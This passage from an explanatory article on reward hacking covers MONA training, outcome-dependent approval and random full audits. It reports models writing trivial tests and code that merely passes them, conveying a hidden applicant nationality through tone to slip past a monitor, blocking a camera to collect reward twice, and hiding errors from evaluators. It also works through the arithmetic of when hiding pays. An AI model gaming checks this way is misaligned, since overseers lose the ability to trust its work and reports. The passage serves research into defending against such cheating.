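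In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to solve it. It earned reward for writing valid, correct tests and then for passing them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that did little more than pass them. Under MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of thorough ones. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it.

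In the loan task, the model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based only on the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor rarely penalised this. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model still reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

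In the third task, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in, but an agent can earn the reward twice if it first blocks the camera with a box. The researchers calculated the approval from a policy that behaves as intended. Agents optimised over one step did the task properly, while agents optimised over many steps blocked the camera. When the approval was noisy, agents needed a longer horizon to succeed at all, but at some horizons they still performed well without blocking the camera.

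*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures for a neural-network version of this task. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath took these figures from the original study's released data, so they confirm its findings without a new training run.

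### Approval that depends on outcomes

MONA stops working if the approval depends on what the agent's action causes. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by having a frozen model decide on each rewritten application and using the result as approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this led the frozen model to make decisions that scored well.

Simulated hindsight has a similar weakness because it rewards advice according to a simulated result. Farquhar and colleagues present it as a remedy for sycophancy, a form of cheating that takes only one step, but argue that agents trained with it can still learn to cheat over several steps. For future superhuman systems, they would rather use foresight and find other ways to stop single-step cheating.

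A developer might want a better forecaster than a human overseer, such as a model trained on resolved questions or a surrogate index. But the forecaster would have to predict the true objective, not the measured reward. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a prediction market that forecasts reward on the loan task. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high reward, and an overseer who relied on their prediction would approve the cheating.

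### What MONA gives up

Against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA would have great difficulty teaching such a move, because an overseer wouldn't approve of it in advance. They propose MONA for much more capable systems, and for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures is unacceptable. They don't recommend it for current systems, because developers can still detect and fix most reward hacking. Byrnes considers MONA too limiting and thinks, with regret, that truly general AI will probably need long-term goals.

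MONA also preserves the overseer's mistakes. Choosing fix X takes one step. If the overseer foresees the maintenance X will need, an approval of −24 brings X's score to −14. If the overseer doesn't foresee it, X scores 10 and Y scores 7, so training favours X as long as the overseer keeps making that mistake. Waiting for the outcome would have exposed the error. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within one step, such as writing a program that simply returns the outputs the tests expect.

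Heath tested approval that is learned and therefore imperfect. In the camera task, one classifier predicted intended behaviour, another predicted cheating, and the difference between them served as the approval. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and mostly ran each version once. The agent may have been too incompetent to cheat, so we can't conclude much from this result about whether learned approval is safe.

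### Occasional full checks

Neither waiting for later outcomes nor using MONA reveals hidden consequences. A developer can find some of them by examining everything the agent did, but this takes a lot of work, so one option is to examine a random share of attempts this way and score the rest with a quicker method.

In the earlier CUDA example, an evaluator with 50% suspicion scored a bare log at −2 and a visible failure at −4, so hiding an error gained 2 points. Suppose that full checks cover a share q of attempts, and that an agent caught hiding an error scores P points below a visible failure. The average gain from hiding is then

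(1 − q) × 2 − q × P,

which is negative when q is above 2/(2 + P). With a penalty of P = 8, the checks have to cover more than 20% of attempts. With P = 38, they have to cover more than 5%. If a check finds only half of the hidden errors, both shares double. Without any penalty, hiding an error pays unless the developer checks every attempt.

Combining very few checks with a very large penalty can distort training. When Bansal and colleagues used profit in dollars as the reward, a crashed attempt counted as −$65,000. Training compared each attempt with the others from the same starting point, so one crash made the others look excellent even when they had earned over $3,000 less than the saved run.

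A penalty also does nothing for an honest agent whose log looks suspicious. The developer can correct both errors by adding

(true value − cheap score) / q

to the cheap score of each checked attempt. With q = 0.2 and r = 1, a hidden failure is truly worth −5. It scores −17 when checked and −2 otherwise, which averages −5. An honest stop, truly worth 1, scores 13 when checked and −2 otherwise, which averages 1. Modelling the evaluator's belief couldn't reliably solve this case, because the feedback was ambiguous, but full checks supply the missing information. The corrected scores are noisy when q is small, and the method fails if the agent can tell which attempts the developer will check.

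*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two language models, describes a real training run in which an AI grader cut the reward to zero for any attempt it confirmed as cheating. The developers also regularly audited records for new ways of cheating. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training, though this excludes any cheating the checks missed.

Cutting the reward for detected cheating to zero is a weak penalty on hard tasks. Suppose an honest failure also earns 0, while a success or an undetected cheat earns 1. If honest attempts succeed 60% of the time, the checks must detect more than 40% of cheating to make it earn less on average than honest work. If honest attempts succeed only 5% of the time, the checks must detect more than 95%.

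### Which remedy addresses which problem

| Remedy | Late consequences | Hidden consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the outcome | Counts those that someone records | Leaves them out |
| Revising a provisional reward | Counts them after a period of training on the guess | Leaves them out |
| MONA | Counts those the overseer foresees | Counts those the overseer infers, and stops rewarding earlier steps that help to hide things |
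| Random full checks | Leaves out those still to come | Counts those the check can find |

In the case of the person with stomach pain, waiting doesn't help unless the company learns the diagnosis, and a full check of the conversation wouldn't reveal it. The reassuring answer is a single step, so under MONA its reward depends entirely on the overseer's judgment. A doctor who took the small risk of serious illness into account would score a recommendation to see a doctor above reassurance. But if the overseer also thinks the pain is harmless and nobody follows up with the patient, none of these remedies will stop the assistant from learning to give the same answer.
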